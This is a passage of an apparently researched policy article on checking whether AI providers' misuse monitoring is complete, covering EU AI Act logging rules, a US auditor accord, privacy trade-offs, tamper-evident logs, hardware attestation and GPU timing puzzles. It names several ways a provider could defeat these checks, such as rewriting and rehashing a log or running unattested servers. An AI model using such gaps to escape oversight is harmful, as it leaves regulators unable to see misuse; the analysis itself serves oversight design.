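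The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, logs might not need to contain prompts, so the logging duty could be compatible with some forms of ZDR.

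Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, and also requires them to monitor how it operates. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Both retention duties cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control.

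None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned for the whole Act to apply by August 2027, but the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Most systems already on the market before these dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

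These three articles don't require anyone to check the logs for missing or altered entries. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they go on sale, but that could only confirm that a system is able to keep logs, not that it later records every event.

The same regulation gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, powers that would suit such a check. For many systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, the Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to retain data. It can also appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses an inspection could face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. But the regulation lets the Office decide whether to look at logs, and a missing log wouldn't be a breach of the logging duties until those duties start.

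The duties also don't cover much of the misuse that worries governments. A general chatbot or coding assistant isn't usually a high-risk system under the Act, even though someone could use it to prepare a cyberattack. Europe could therefore have good logs of how an employer's software ranked job applicants without requiring similar logs of the requests that Anthropic's and OpenAI's misuse filters examine.

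### Auditors first, standards later

The United States has taken a voluntary route. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

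The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies set them for four of its goals. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalties for missing the date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding.

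Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that January is also the deadline for board reviews. The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Starting early has some value because auditors need time to learn how a company's systems work. But a company could hire an auditor for a narrow job and then argue that the job meets the later standards.

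The reported terms don't require anyone to check logs of customers' requests. "Monitoring the safety of models" could mean testing how a model behaves, which an auditor could do without opening such a log. It could also include checking whether the company's misuse filters examine all its traffic. The January standards are the obvious place to define what the phrase covers.

Auditors also lack an agreed method. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and research what AI security most needed, and protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. Some of the team disclose that they work for a company that sells such audits, so they have a commercial interest in that result.

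Proposals in Congress, and one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would go further by placing evaluators inside AI labs. None was law in early December 2026. OpenAI's programme with four outside organisations is a voluntary version of this.

An evaluator working inside a company could compare the number of requests with the number the filters had examined, and could notice when an engineer switched a filter off. But being on site isn't enough by itself, since the OCC examined TD Bank every year and still heard that Zelle monitoring was in place. A law that places evaluators inside companies would also need to give them the full list of requests, or at least a count, and let them choose what to test. Otherwise they would depend on briefings, as the OCC did.

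### When privacy hides the records

The privacy protections that customers want can also limit what overseers see. ZDR is the simplest case. If a provider kept no text, investigators who learn about a new form of misuse can't search last month's requests for it, even if the provider wants to help.

Storing the text with the customer solves this only if the customer cooperates. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, the customer can hold the text and receives the flags. The arrangement works well when a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to catch the thief. But if the customer is misusing the model, the customer receives the flags and holds the evidence.

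Keeping logs in customers' accounts also complicates access for governments. Article 21 of the EU AI Act will let an authority make a reasoned request for a high-risk system's logs, but the provider has to supply them only if it controls them. If the logs are in customers' accounts, the authority might have to approach each customer. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, so one company might still have a log after another has deleted a similar one.

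Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can block overseers' access more thoroughly. If a server has no way to export prompts, even an inspector with a valid warrant can't get them from it without making the provider change the software or attacking the hardware.

An overseer can answer some questions about monitoring without reading customers' text. To check whether monitoring covers every request, an overseer needs counts of requests and filter results, which don't have to include any text. To check whether the filter works, a tester can use prompts written for the purpose. Someone has to read a customer's text only when the overseer wants to know what that customer was doing. A government could therefore learn a good deal about whether monitoring works without asking providers to store everyone's prompts. Storing them would also create more data that courts or thieves could obtain.

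But overseers would have to accept that test prompts only show how a filter handles misuse that testers have thought of, and that a count can't show whether the filter judged a real request correctly.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A *tamper-evident log* makes later changes to records visible. In a common design, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

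If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. An overseer who has kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect this without having seen the entries. Without an outside copy, the company could rewrite the entry, recalculate the chain and show the overseer a log that looked consistent.

Anthropic calls its log of staff access tamper-proof, but that log wouldn't show whether filters examined every request. No one seems to have published a test of a tamper-evident log of an AI provider's monitoring.

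Such a log also can't show events that nobody recorded. At TD Bank, it would have preserved the 564 reports with the wrong name but contained nothing about the 14.6 billion transactions that the software never screened. It helps in an investigation because it protects against people hiding records after the fact, but overseers still need to compare it with another source to know whether it is complete.

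### Attested monitoring

An overseer who had studied a provider's monitoring software could use attestation to confirm that a server was running it, without reading any customer's prompts.

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested a related idea with PAL\*M, a property attestation system. Someone asks the system to carry out an operation on a model, such as a chat session, and sends it a challenge. The system measures the inputs and outputs, and the hardware signs the result. In tests on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, the overhead was less than 11% for common operations. The researchers aimed to keep overhead low compared with ordinary confidential computing, so this probably comes on top of the slowdown from using a TEE. They also checked a formal model of the protocol with Tamarin Prover, which confirmed its security under their assumptions.

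Those assumptions exclude physical attacks and side channels, so the system has the same weakness against a provider with physical access to the hardware. It also produces evidence only for operations that someone asks it to attest, so a provider could supply valid evidence for many chat sessions while running others on ordinary servers without attestation.

PAL\*M can do more for training data. It combines the records that a program reads into one fingerprint, which is the same whatever order they are read in. An authority that knows the right fingerprint for a dataset can tell if a record is missing or different. Nobody has the right fingerprint for next week's prompts, because nobody knows in advance what customers will send.

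### Measuring whether a chip is busy

If a provider might be running undeclared servers, overseers could try to measure how much its GPUs are working. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs can't keep a tamper-proof record of their own use. Even on an H100, whoever controls the machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Attestation doesn't fill this gap, because it identifies the software and configuration but doesn't show how much work the chip has done.

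The researchers instead send the GPU puzzles and time the answers. In one type, the GPU guesses inputs until a hash falls below a target. If one guess in a billion succeeds, the GPU needs a billion guesses on average, but the checker can confirm the answer with a single calculation. A GPU that is busy with other work takes longer. Other puzzles test the GPU's matrix calculations, which make up most of the computation in large AI models. Others test its speed on steps it can't do in parallel, or whether data is in its own memory.

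The checker repeats this over many rounds and compares the average time with a limit:

average time per round ≤ 1 / minimum rate

For example, if the GPU should complete at least two rounds a second, the average round must take no more than half a second. A slower average suggests that the chip was doing something else or that the operator had sent the puzzle to another machine.

Monfared and colleagues report that the delays revealed meaningful patterns of use, even without trusted hardware. But they call their measurements heuristic indicators and don't claim that the measurements are proof or would withstand every determined cheat. The puzzles can also use considerable power and produce extra heat, which would noticeably raise the electricity bill of a provider with thousands of GPUs.

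Timing could help challenge a claim that a group of servers was idle, but its main limit for oversight of misuse is that it couldn't show whether a filter examined the requests on a busy chip. It also works only on machines that the overseer knows about and can reach.

### What incomplete monitoring can still do

Provider monitoring still has some value despite these weaknesses. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse in recent months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't show what share of the misuse the company caught. But each case Anthropic caught gave it a chance to close an account or warn a victim.

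TD Bank's records contain better evidence of deterrence by other banks' monitoring. The man whose name was missing from the 564 reports had tried to launder money through many financial institutions. About 72% of the $653 million in his scheme went through TD. According to the Department of Justice, he favored the bank because its policies were by far the most permissive. Another network made about 70% of its withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts, and TD's managers acknowledged in 2019 that safeguards at similar banks were driving such customers to theirs. The other banks' monitoring was surely imperfect too, but it was good enough to make criminals prefer TD.

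Even TD's monitoring had some effect. Alerts and reports from branch staff eventually led the bank to report about 70% of the suspicious activity in that man's network to the authorities, although it left out his name.

How a company chooses what to monitor can matter as much as how much it monitors. If TD had screened a random 8% of its transactions, there would have been an 88% chance of screening at least one of any 25 that a launderer made. Screening might not have caught the launderer, but it would have made repeated misuse risky. TD instead excluded whole types of transaction, so some customers could have made thousands of transactions without the software screening any. An AI provider that can't examine everything closely would probably deter more misuse by monitoring all its products unpredictably than by monitoring a few thoroughly.

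The criminals' preference for TD also shows the risk of relying on the most careful companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI monitor well, some people will switch to providers that don't, and others will run models on their own computers, where no provider can monitor them. So if the large providers report less misuse, there may be less of it, their filters may have started missing it, or it may have moved elsewhere.
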